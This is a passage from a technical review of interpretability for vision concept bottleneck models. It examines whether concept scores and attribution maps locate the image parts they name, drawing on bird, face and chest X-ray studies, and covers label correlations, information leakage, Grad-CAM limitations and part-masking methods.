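Everything in the picture that contributed to the winning match lies inside this patch, which is about 15% as wide as the picture. The patch doesn't show which of its own pixels mattered, but it is small enough to distinguish a head from a tail. Margeloiu and colleagues' worry about the attribution method no longer applies. But the test covers only this specially built model, because the standard models have no comparable small patches.

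The table shows how often the centre of the patch fell within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint on a picture 224 pixels wide (PCK with a tolerance of 0.15). A random point would be that close about 7% of the time. The training used no keypoints, and the two versions of the model differ only in their concept labels.

| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
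| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model locates head concepts well but mostly predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head too. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the shared labels. When every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, any feature that identifies the species also predicts all of those concepts, and on these birds the head identifies the species best. A patch on the head is therefore good evidence for "yellow belly", and sometimes better evidence than the belly, which may be hidden.

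With instance-level labels, the score for a concept has to vary within a species, so the head is less useful for predicting concepts about other parts. The score for body concepts more than doubles. The measure may account for part of the body's low score, because a patch can lie on a large belly and still be more than 34 pixels from its keypoint. But this applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain the improvement.

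The overall score rose only from 0.42 to 0.48 because head concepts became harder to locate. Tails and legs remained at about the level of a random point. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description on different parts. The patch was closer to the correct part than to the other one 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing. All these tests leave out cases where the model missed the concept, and the two versions were tested on somewhat different sets of photographs.

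In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) provide cleaner evidence that labels matter, using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, and the model has to name the poker hand. When the labels were accurate and the cards appeared in many different combinations, typically 70–80% of a concept's positive attribution fell on the right card, with no change to the architecture or training method. When each hand always contained the same three cards, most maps were wrong. The main exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands. The two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the model could not learn from the labels which was which.

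### How much of the species is in the concept scores

A concept's score can contain information about the species from more than the head, because a network that sees the whole picture can combine the head, posture and background. Saralajew and colleagues measured this effect by training concept models on networks with different receptive fields. They froze each model's 112 concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from those scores alone. All the models in the table learned from class-level labels.

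| Network | Area each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Every row uses the same concept names, but the ResNet-50 scores contain far more information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of this information comes from beyond a local patch. They add that changing the network may change more than its receptive field, so the numbers don't measure exactly how much the wider view contributes.

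Some of the lost information was legitimate evidence. A patch 9 pixels wide can't contain a striped wing or the outline of a bill, and concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy. The fall from 43% to 16% is therefore weak evidence about hidden species cues. The step from ResNet-50 to BagNet-33 is more informative, since concept accuracy drops by only about 5 points while species accuracy drops by 29.

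Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the human labels support, but this comparison is loose. The 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels, and the same model trained on instance-level labels gives only 25%. The localisation results also show that many of the scores behind the 43% depended on the head, so a similar total doesn't mean that the information came from the named parts.

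When the BagNet-33 model learned to predict the species jointly with the concepts, the species accuracy from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Blurring the part

The audit's last test applies to any model. For each concept present in a photograph, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part it names and recorded how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred random regions and unrelated parts. They ran the test on the BagNet-33 model and on a concept embedding model (CEM), both trained on class-level labels. A CEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. It calculates the displayed score from this vector, but predicts the species from the vectors themselves.

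BagNet-33's scores fell by 0.437 on average when the right part was blurred, 0.284 for an unrelated part and 0.082 for a random region. The CEM's scores fell by 0.034 for the right part, 0.031 for an unrelated part and 0.017 for a random region. The two sets of falls aren't directly comparable, because BagNet-33's scores are cosines, which run from −1 to 1, and the CEM's are probabilities, which run from 0 to 1. The models also differ in their underlying network and in how the pictures were cropped, so Saralajew and colleagues compare the falls only within each model.

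Within the CEM, blurring the right part had almost the same effect on the concept scores as blurring an unrelated one. Yet blurring the right part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, an effect hardly visible in the concept scores that a user would inspect. One reason for caution is that the evidence for a concept can weaken considerably while its probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.99. The species prediction doesn't depend on those probabilities, so it could react more strongly.

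The average for BagNet-33 also combines very different results for different parts. Blurring the named part lowered scores by 0.755 for head concepts but by only 0.135 for other concepts. This direct test of what the scores depend on supports the localisation result. The model responds to local evidence, but for many concepts that evidence is on a different part from the one named.

### Can extra information be harmless?

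Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score or vector contains information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated it with knee X-rays, where a model predicts the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts. They trained models with just one concept each. A model given only the true value of the eighth concept had a typical error of 0.78 in the severity grade. A jointly trained model with a single score for that concept had an error of 0.45. The score must therefore have contained information about severity that the concept doesn't provide.

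Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat leakage as a defect. They measure how much the concepts reveal about the class and about each other beyond what they should, and offer guidelines for designing models with less leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles from a list that omits scales unless it gets the missing information another way.

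In his notation, $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is the information that the picture $X$ provides about the class $Y$ beyond the concepts $C$. If the list is complete, this is about zero. If not, he splits the representation of each concept into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that stands for the concept and a remainder $R_i$. The leakage is benign if the remainders together hold what the list lacks:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

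What concept $i$ contributes to the class prediction must also sit in $\bar{C}_i$, which lets a user correct the concept without disturbing the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this condition localisation, but it concerns where information sits inside the model, not in the picture.

To encourage both conditions, he adds a training term that measures the error in the predicted class after setting every concept to its true value. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a model that has 500 unlabelled numbers in addition to its concept scores. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to have almost no leakage, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. The model with the unlabelled numbers also improved more when he corrected its concepts.

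He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the added training term, only 2.0 were the same. This is good evidence that extra information doesn't have to displace the concepts in the final step of the prediction.

However, none of these measurements depends on where the evidence is in the photograph. A "wing colour" score based on the head would pass all of them if it usually matched the label. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues similarly treat leakage and locality as separate problems, because a score can contain no extra information about the class and still change when someone alters the wrong part of the picture.

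Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless and that CUB's list of concepts is incomplete, but they argue that researchers must find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. In the CEM, some of it comes from vectors that the user never sees. The model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, but a classifier trained on its displayed scores reached only 69.7%, and one trained on its vectors reached 75.0%. This leakage might count as benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, and CEMs respond well to corrections in his experiments, but that doesn't explain why the displayed scores hardly change when the part disappears.

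High accuracy doesn't show whether the region for a concept falls on the part it names. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) describes a model that ties each concept to a part. Its species accuracy was nearly the same whether or not its attention fell on the right parts.

The practical disagreement is about users' corrections to concept scores. Suppose a model's "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, and a user lowers it after seeing that the beak is straight. The model has learned to treat a low score as evidence against certain species, so the correction may have an effect the user didn't intend. Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that corrections can improve accuracy despite leakage, but he supplied the correct values from the dataset's labels. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections. Neither study tested whether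 a correction still helps when a person makes it by looking at the named part but the score depends on a different part.

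## Why do the regions for different parts overlap?

For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, a small brown bird, Furby and colleagues found that a concept model's attribution maps for "brown crown" (the top of the head) and "pointed wings" looked alike. The model scored the two concepts 0.9973 and 0.9980 respectively. The researchers suspected that the model had learned one set of features that predicts several concepts accurately.

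Regions for different parts can overlap for several reasons, and some overlap is not a fault. The method used to draw the map can blur separate regions together, and a model may not learn to separate two concepts if the labels don't require it to. Information about a bird's wing can also reach the features at its head, so a score calculated from the head may still depend on the wing.

### Overlap that should be there

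An eye is inside the head, so a perfect map for the eye would lie inside a perfect map for the head. A wing's colour and pattern belong to the same feathers. Jeon, Lee and colleagues therefore annotated bird parts rather than individual concepts when they tested their *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, so every concept about the wing has the same correct region.

Other overlaps are partial. Saralajew and colleagues used a list to match concepts with keypoints, in which "upperparts" covers the back and the crown, and "underparts" covers the belly and the breast. A map for "brown upperparts" should therefore share the crown with a map for "brown crown". The list leaves out size, overall shape and main colour because these describe the whole bird. The same issue arises with faces. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues,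 2026) puts twelve attributes into one group for the mouth and jaw, including "smiling", "goatee" and "rosy cheeks".

Part masks show how much overlap to expect. If an eye fills 20 pixels of a head that fills 400, the IoU of the two masks is 0.05. If the attributed regions for the two parts have an IoU of 0.9, most of that overlap needs another explanation. The masks for wing colour and wing pattern are identical, so even complete overlap between their attributed regions is not evidence of a problem.

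### Several parts in one cell

On the common 7 by 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels across, which is wider than many beaks. If a bird's eye and beak fall in the same cell, Grad-CAM gives them the same heat before it enlarges the map, even if the network can distinguish them.

Enlarging the map increases the overlap. Software usually fills in the pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells by interpolation. With the simplest smooth version, the heat from a single hot cell fades to zero at the centres of the cells next to it, so it spreads over a square 64 pixels wide, four times the area of the cell. The maps for two parts in neighbouring cells therefore overlap even if each concept activates only its own cell.

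Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, with cells only 4 pixels wide. But as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains, these layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and maps drawn from them are noisier and less specific to a class. The paper's method uses a deep layer to clean up the map from a shallow one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews other ways to sharpen the map, such as merging several layers or combining maps from transformed copies of the picture.

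Grad-CAM has a second weakness that a finer grid would not fix. It gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all cells. Suppose one feature map responds to red and has a value of 1 at both the cell over a cardinal's head and the cell over its wing. The "red wing" score depends only on the wing cell, so the gradient there is 1 and the gradient in the other 48 cells is 0. The average is 1/49, and Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by it, so the head gets as much heat as the wing. The map for "red head" would be the same, even though the two scores depend on different cells.

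The HiResCAM variant avoids this by multiplying each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient, which in the example highlights only the wing. The two methods agree when a network averages each feature map over the grid and applies a linear classifier, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. They can disagree when the classifier weights grid positions differently, as VGG's does, or when a concept score uses only the highest-scoring cell.

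Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this weakness by building a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They modified VGG to have a final grid of 14 by 14 cells and permanently cut the connections from the lowest nine rows to the classifier. The cells above those rows have large receptive fields that reach downwards, so only a strip 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image, has no influence at all. The trained network's top five predictions still included the right class 87.0% of the time.

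Taimeskhanov and colleagues made pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the area the classifier could use and one in a strip that could not affect its score. Grad-CAM and related methods still put heat on the strip. They also proved a similar result for a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, whose classifier has no connections to the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected heat is above zero wherever the picture isn't black, even in places the classifier cannot use. The proof covers only random weights, but the experiment found the same problem after training.

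Furby and colleagues made the maps of the wren with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces each score back to the pixels. This method doesn't enlarge a coarse grid or give each feature map a single weight, so neither weakness can explain the overlap in these maps.

### Concepts with the same labels

With class-level labels, a concept is a list of 200 yes-or-no answers, one for each species in CUB. Two concepts that are present in exactly the same species have the same list. Suppose every species with a brown crown also has pointed wings, and no other species has either. The training loss for a concept $i$ with labels $c_i(x)$ and score $s(x)$ is

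$$L_i(s) = -\sum_x \big[\, c_i(x)\log \sigma(s(x)) + (1-c_i(x))\log(1-\sigma(s(x)))\,\big]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. If $c_i(x) = c_j(x)$ for every training picture, then $L_i(s) = L_j(s)$ for every possible scoring function $s$. A function based on the crown has the same loss under either name, and so does a function based on the wings. You could swap the names of the two concepts and the loss would not change. The words "crown" and "wings" are for people and have no role in the calculation.

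Many concept models even make the two scores identical. A shared network produces features $g(x)$, and each concept has its own weights $w_i$, so that $s_i(x) = w_i \cdot g(x)$ plus a constant. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. For any fixed features, only one set of weights then minimises a concept's loss plus the penalty, so two concepts with the same labels end up with the same weights and the same attribution map if training converges. In practice training stops a little earlier, and the random starting weights may leave small differences, but these are unrelated to crowns or wings.

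Regions also overlap when two concepts have opposite labels. If one concept is present exactly when the other is absent, the best weights for one are the negative of the best weights for the other. Their gradients then differ only in sign, so a map of absolute values is the same for both.

The regions for two concepts can overlap even if their labels don't match exactly. Suppose the concepts differ in only 4 of the 200 species. CUB's usual training set has 4,796 photographs, or about 24 per species, so only about 96 photographs show any difference between the concepts. A model that gave both concepts the same score could get one entirely right and the other right in 98% of photographs. Standard models achieve about 95% on CUB, so concept accuracy would not reveal the problem.

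Correlated labels can improve a model's accuracy by letting it predict one concept from another. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured handwritten digits that varied how often each number appeared in its own colour, from 0% to 100% of the time. The more often number and colour matched, the more accurate the model became on both the concepts and the final task, because it could predict the number from the colour. Number and colour occupy the same pixels here, so the experiment doesn't test which part of the image the model uses for each concept.

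For birds, this is how the head comes to stand in for other parts when all photographs of a species share their concept labels.

### Scores built on the same features

Even when their labels differ, two concepts can have similar maps because their scores use the same features. The gradient map makes this easy to see. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how fast each feature in $g(x)$ changes with each pixel, with one row per feature and one column per pixel. The gradient of the score $s_i = w_i \cdot g(x)$ is then

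$$\nabla_x s_i = J^{T} w_i$$

All concepts have the same $J$, so only the weights can make their maps different. The difference between two maps is

$$\lVert J^{T} w_i - J^{T} w_j \rVert = \lVert J^{T}(w_i - w_j) \rVert \le \lVert J \rVert \, \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert J \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $J^T$ can stretch a vector. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

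$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Two unit-length weight vectors are 0.447 apart when their cosine is 0.9 and 0.141 apart when it is 0.99, compared with 1.414 when they are at right angles. Converting the score into a probability multiplies the whole map by one number, which changes its brightness but not its pattern.

The bound is an upper limit on the difference between the two maps. If both maps are faint compared with $\lVert J \rVert$, they can look completely different and still be within the limit. But when the maps are strong and the weights are nearly parallel, the maps have to be similar.

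It is tempting to conclude that orthogonal weights, meaning weights at right angles, would give separate regions. They don't guarantee it. Take a picture with just two pixels, $a$ on the head and $b$ on the wing, and a network with two features:

$$g_1 = a + b, \qquad g_2 = a - b$$

Let the score for "brown crown" be the feature $g_1$ and the score for "pointed wings" be the feature $g_2$, so the weights on the two features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The gradients of the scores with respect to the head and wing pixels are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. When the map shows absolute values, each concept has equal heat on the head and the wing, so the two maps are identical. The maps overlap even though the weights are orthogonal, because both features depend on both parts.

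There is also a pattern that recurs in the map of almost every concept. The score can be written as a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the concept's weights and the features. A score can therefore rise because the features point more towards the concept or simply because the feature vector gets longer. Splitting $w_i$ into a piece along $g$ and a piece $r_i$ at right angles to it gives

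$$\nabla_x s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \cos\theta_i \; \nabla_x \lVert g \rVert + J^{T} r_i$$

The gradient of $\lVert g \rVert$ is the same for every concept, so every map includes the same pattern, at a strength that depends on the concept. For example, if the feature vector gets longer whenever the bird is easier to see, the shared pattern might cover the whole bird.

Saralajew and colleagues found that, in a standard concept model trained on CUB, the product of the two vectors' lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores, leaving 0.3% for the cosine. Longer feature vectors also tended to have more concepts at their maximum scores at once, with a correlation of 0.575. Forcing both vectors to have length 1 removed this correlation, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. This is only indirect evidence that the shared pattern dominates the heatmaps, because the measurements were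 of scores rather than maps and the model was not very accurate even before the change.

Using only the cosine creates another problem if all the concepts share one feature vector, because a model can then give two concepts high scores on the same patch only if their concept vectors are close together. For example, if the feature vector for a patch of wing has a cosine of 0.9 with both "red wing" and "striped wing", those two concept vectors must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other, even though one concept describes colour and the other pattern. Saralajew and colleagues avoided this by giving each concept its own projection of the features. On a ResNet-50, concept accuracy was 95.8% with separate projections and 82.5% with a shared one. On BagNet-33, where each feature depends on a small patch, it was 90.4% and 77.2% respectively.

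### How correlated labels become similar directions

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, show how correlations in the data can end up in the weights. They used concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that researchers calculate after training. The version they chose amounts to half the difference between two averages:

$$w_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{mean of } g \text{ with concept } i \;-\; \text{mean of } g \text{ without it}\big)$$

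If most people with neckties in the photographs also have beards, the pictures with neckties will differ from the rest in beards as well as neckties. The "necktie" vector will then point partly in the "beard" direction. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that correlated concepts can lead to misleading explanations in this way.

To test the idea, Erogullari and colleagues added two artificial marks to photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. They stamped a date on 40% of the photos of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also placed a white box at a random position in 50% of the stamped photos and 10% of the unstamped ones. If the marks add their effects to the features, the "timestamp" vector contains the box's direction at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of its full strength. The heatmap for "timestamp" did mark the box as well as the timestamp.

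Their remedy calculates all the concept vectors together. They put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $C$ and add a penalty for any pair that isn't orthogonal:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \, \lVert C C^{T} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps each vector pointing towards its concept. The second is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With a moderate $\alpha$, the vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles and still separated pictures with a concept from pictures without it about as well as before. With a very large $\alpha$, they separated the pictures much less well.

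Making the concept vectors orthogonal moved more of the heat for "timestamp" onto the timestamp itself. The network did not change, so at least some of the overlap came from the concept vector. On real faces, the original maps for "blond hair" and "necktie" each had negative values on the other's region, because the two attributes rarely occur together. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced this effect too.

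Erogullari and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on heatmaps. The network had learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair, and they tried to stop this by removing the timestamp's direction from the features while the network ran. Removing the original vector raised accuracy on stamped pictures only a little and significantly lowered it on unmarked ones. When they removed the orthogonal vector instead, the network did well on both. The original vector evidently contained information that the network needed for other purposes.

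Concept activation vectors are easier to correct than the weights of a concept bottleneck model, because the network doesn't use the vectors to make its predictions. As the two-pixel example shows, orthogonal vectors help only to the extent that the features separate the parts.

### Information about one part at another

Some models try to keep an explanation local by using only the features at the relevant part. To score "black bill", for instance, they use only the grid cells over the head. This works only if the features at the head describe the head. Aniraj and colleagues call the failure of this assumption metonymy, after the figure of speech that refers to something by the name of a related thing, such as "the crown" for a monarch.

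A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture by a vector called a token. It also has a few prefix tokens, which belong to no patch and collect information from the whole picture. In each layer, attention updates every token $z_p$ by adding a weighted mixture of the tokens $z_q$:

$$z_p \leftarrow z_p + \sum_q a_{pq}\, V z_q$$

The weights $a_{pq}$ depend on the picture, and $V$ is a learned matrix. After a single layer, the token at the head may already contain information about the wing, and a typical network repeats this mixing over a dozen layers. In convolutional networks, large receptive fields can have the same effect.

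Leakage can distort attribution maps in opposite ways, depending on how far back they trace a score. If a map traces the score back to the pixels, leakage spreads the heat over several parts. If it stops at the last grid, as Grad-CAM and most attention maps do, it may show a tidy region on the head even though the head's features depend on the wing. Maps that don't overlap therefore don't prove that a model treats the parts separately.

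Aniraj and colleagues measured leakage by comparing two ways of calculating a part's features. A program first divided each bird or face into parts without using part labels. In *late masking*, they ran the network on the whole picture and then averaged the tokens inside the part, as most part-based models do. In *early masking*, they set attention between parts to zero in every layer and gave each part its own copy of the prefix tokens, so the features for the head came only from patches of the head.

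Next, they trained a linear classifier on the features of each part to predict all the attributes, including those of other parts. If the features are local, the head should predict the bill's colour much better than the tail does. *Part specificity* (PS) measures this advantage for each part $g$:

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

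The set $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match $g$, and $K_g^-$ contains the others. The mean average precision, $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$, measures how well the features of part $k$ predict the attributes of $g$. The final score averages $\mathrm{PS}_g$ over the parts.

Natural correlations between parts can cause a low PS even without leakage. If birds with black bills usually have black tails, the tail's colour helps predict the bill's. Early masking removes leakage but keeps these correlations, so the gap between the two conditions shows the effect of leakage.

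| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels, CLIP from pictures with captions, and MAE by filling in hidden patches. With late masking, the right part scored hardly better than the wrong ones in all four networks. SelfPatch, trained to keep features local, and SAM, trained on object outlines, did somewhat better on faces but remained far below the other networks' early-masking scores. Neither has a prefix token that summarises the picture, so Aniraj and colleagues could not test them with early masking.

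Averaged over the seven networks that Aniraj and colleagues tested with and without early masking, early masking roughly doubled PS on CUB and raised it about sevenfold on CelebA. These increases are somewhat smaller than the threefold and tenfold rises they describe. Even with early masking, PS stayed low on CUB, probably because the colours of different parts are correlated in real birds. In people, wearing a hat is much less closely correlated with smiling.

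The two conditions also differ in pooling, since late masking averages the patch tokens while early masking uses the part's prefix token. A prefix token may summarise a region better than an average does, which could raise the score of the right part and increase PS without any change in leakage. Averaging the patch tokens in both conditions would have avoided this problem. The different pooling might fully explain the result for MAE on the birds, where PS rose only from 0.033 to 0.040, but it is less likely to account for the sevenfold increase on faces.

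PS also measures what a new classifier can extract from the features, which may be more than an existing concept model uses. But nothing keeps such a model from using the leaked information if it helps predict the labels.

### Chest X-rays

A bird's bill is always on its head, but a shadow on an X-ray can be in many places. For such cases Aniraj and colleagues use the *most predictive part overlap* (MPPO). For each finding $a$, they choose the discovered part $k_a^*$ whose features give the highest score. They then count how often this part touches the area $G_a$ that radiologists outlined:

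$$\mathrm{MPPO}_a = \frac{|\{x \in S_a : M_{k_a^*}(x) \cap G_a(x) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_a|}$$

$S_a$ is the set of X-rays with the finding, and $M_{k_a^*}(x)$ is the mask of the chosen part. The test is lenient because a single shared pixel counts as an overlap.

RAD DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, averaged 0.53 over ten findings with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. DINOv3, which had no special medical training, averaged 0.49 with late masking and 0.57 with early masking. So even with this generous rule, the part that most strongly suggested a finding often didn't touch it.

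The effect of early masking varied widely between findings. For RAD DINO, it raised the score for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from 0.40 to 0.90, but the score for lung lesions fell from 0.43 to 0.36. All the pneumothorax scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that they come from only about ten X-rays, so that jump may not be reliable. The overall improvement is more reliable, but it is modest and some findings barely changed.

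### A model in two stages

Early masking requires the locations of the parts, so Aniraj and colleagues built a model that finds the parts in a first stage and isolates them in a second stage.

In the first stage, a fixed transformer computes features for the whole picture, and the model assigns each patch to a part or to the background. Each part $k$ then gives every attribute $c$ a score $S_{c,k}$. The model combines these scores, giving more weight to the higher ones:

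$$W_{c,k} = \frac{e^{S_{c,k}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{c,j}}}, \qquad \hat{y}_c = \sum_k W_{c,k}\, S_{c,k}$$

Training encourages a part that gives a high score for an attribute to cover the evidence for that attribute. In the second stage, another transformer processes the parts separately with early masking and predicts the attributes again in the same way. The errors from both stages help adjust the parts.

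The training also discourages the features of different parts from being too similar, which earlier methods did by pushing the parts' feature vectors to be orthogonal. Aniraj and colleagues object that a bird's head and wing share colours and textures, and that this penalty suppresses what they have in common. They first subtract the parts' average vector, then make only the remaining differences orthogonal. On CUB, agreement between the discovered and the labelled parts rose from 62.3 to 73.9 on the adjusted Rand index, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

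The main difficulty is the mask between the stages. A *hard* mask assigns each patch to exactly one part, which prevents leakage. But a patch outside the mask has no effect on the second stage, so training gets little information about whether including it would help. A *soft* mask gives patches graded membership and provides this information, but it lets weak signals from other parts through. The *straight-through* method combines the two by using hard masks to compute the output $H$ and soft masks to compute the gradient:

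$$H = \mathrm{sg}(H_{\text{hard}}) + H_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{sg}(H_{\text{soft}})$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The two soft terms therefore cancel in the output, and only the $H_{\text{soft}}$ outside $\mathrm{sg}$ contributes a gradient.

| Model | PS, CUB | PS, CelebA | MPPO, X-rays | Agreement with parts, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
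| One stage | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 | 50.3 |
| Two stages, hard masks | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 | 71.0 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 | 73.9 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 42.0 |

The straight-through version did best overall. On X-rays, soft masks did far worse than the one-stage model, which Aniraj and colleagues take as proof that even slight leakage lets the model return to its old shortcuts. Other results fit this explanation less well. On faces, soft masks had the same PS as the straight-through version. On X-rays, hard masks scored slightly below the one-stage model even though they allowed no leakage between parts.

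The size of the discovered parts may explain more of the X-ray results. Aniraj and colleagues report that the straight-through version produced larger parts and found both lungs, while the other versions often covered only the left lung. A larger part is more likely to touch the radiologists' outline, so MPPO would rise even if the model used the same evidence. The researchers also trained the transformer in the second stage but kept the one in the one-stage model fixed, so masking wasn't the only change.

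Isolating the parts also makes the model less accurate and slower. Using the second stage alone, attribute prediction scores fell from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces (mean average precision) and from 87.6 to 81.0 on X-rays (area under the ROC curve), but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. The two-stage model is less than half as fast as the one-stage model. Adding the scores of the two stages gave better predictions than the one-stage model on all three datasets. However, the combined score can't be credited to isolated parts, because it includes evidence from the first stage, where information can move freely between parts.

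### Which test identifies which cause

Hiding a part shows whether a score depends on it but not why. If the "wing colour" score stays the same when the wing is hidden, the cause could be the labels, the shared features or leakage. Finding out which requires changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overlap | Compare the overlap of the maps with that of the part masks | The two overlaps are similar |
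| Coarse or badly weighted map | Redraw the map from another layer, or cell by cell, without retraining | The regions separate |
| Labels | Compare the concepts' labels, then retrain with labels that vary separately | The labels nearly match, and retraining moves the regions apart |
| Shared features | Map the difference between the two scores, or make the concept vectors orthogonal | The common region fades |
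| Leakage between parts | Compute each part's features with early masking | The wrong parts become worse at predicting the attribute |

*MalariAI* (2026) shows how to test whether the map is at fault. Its classifier identifies malaria parasites in pictures of single blood cells, 64 pixels wide. At first, the share of the heat inside the parasite's box was no better than chance. These maps came from the last layer, which had a grid of only about 2 by 2, so the researchers redrew them from several earlier layers without retraining the classifier. Two of these layers had 4 by 4 grids, but only the deeper one gave results clearly better than chance. The layer therefore needed both a finer grid and features that were useful for the classification. Anyone who tries just one finer layer could wrongly conclude that the map was not at fault.

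Mapping the difference between two scores tests for shared features. The gradient of $s_i - s_j$ is $J^{T}(w_i - w_j)$, so anything common to both maps cancels. In the two-pixel example, both maps had equal heat on the head and the wing, but the map of the difference is $(0,2)$, with heat only on the wing. Finer-CAM does this for classes by explaining why the network preferred one class to a similar one. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, this improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars. Using it on pairs of concepts would be a natural extension. If the difference map is almost empty, the two scores are nearly the same function, and the first thing to check is whether the two concepts have matching labels.

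The best evidence for the effect of labels comes from the BagNet-33 model of Saralajew and colleagues. The model's small patches rule out a misleading map and leakage from distant parts, and each concept has its own projection. Changing only the labels moved many wing and body predictions from the head to the correct part. None of the other causes can explain this change.

Tail and leg concepts remained hard to locate even then. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too close to the edge of the bird for the grid. The noisy labels could also be responsible, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

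## How can training push attributions onto regions people mark?

Better concept labels moved some of the bird regions onto the right part without any information about where the parts were. A more direct approach is to draw the attribution map during training and add a penalty when the heat falls in the wrong place. Researchers call this explanation-guided training or model guidance. Its objective adds a penalty on the map to the usual classification loss:

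$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}(A, M)$$

Here $A$ is the attribution map for a class in the picture, $M$ is a mask that people drew, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the map. When $\lambda = 0$, training is ordinary.

Training adjusts each of the network's weights according to how the penalty changes with that weight, so most versions need a differentiable map, such as the input gradient or Grad-CAM. These maps already contain a gradient, so training requires differentiating twice, which makes it slower.

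Most of the masks in this research cover whole objects. Training with a mask of a whole bird can help move attribution from the branch to the bird, but not from the bird's head to its wing. It therefore does not help correct a map for "wing pattern" that highlights the head.

### Penalising gradients outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed an early version of this penalty. People mark the pixels that should not matter, and the penalty is the squared gradient at those pixels:

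$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_{n,d} \Big( B_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2$$
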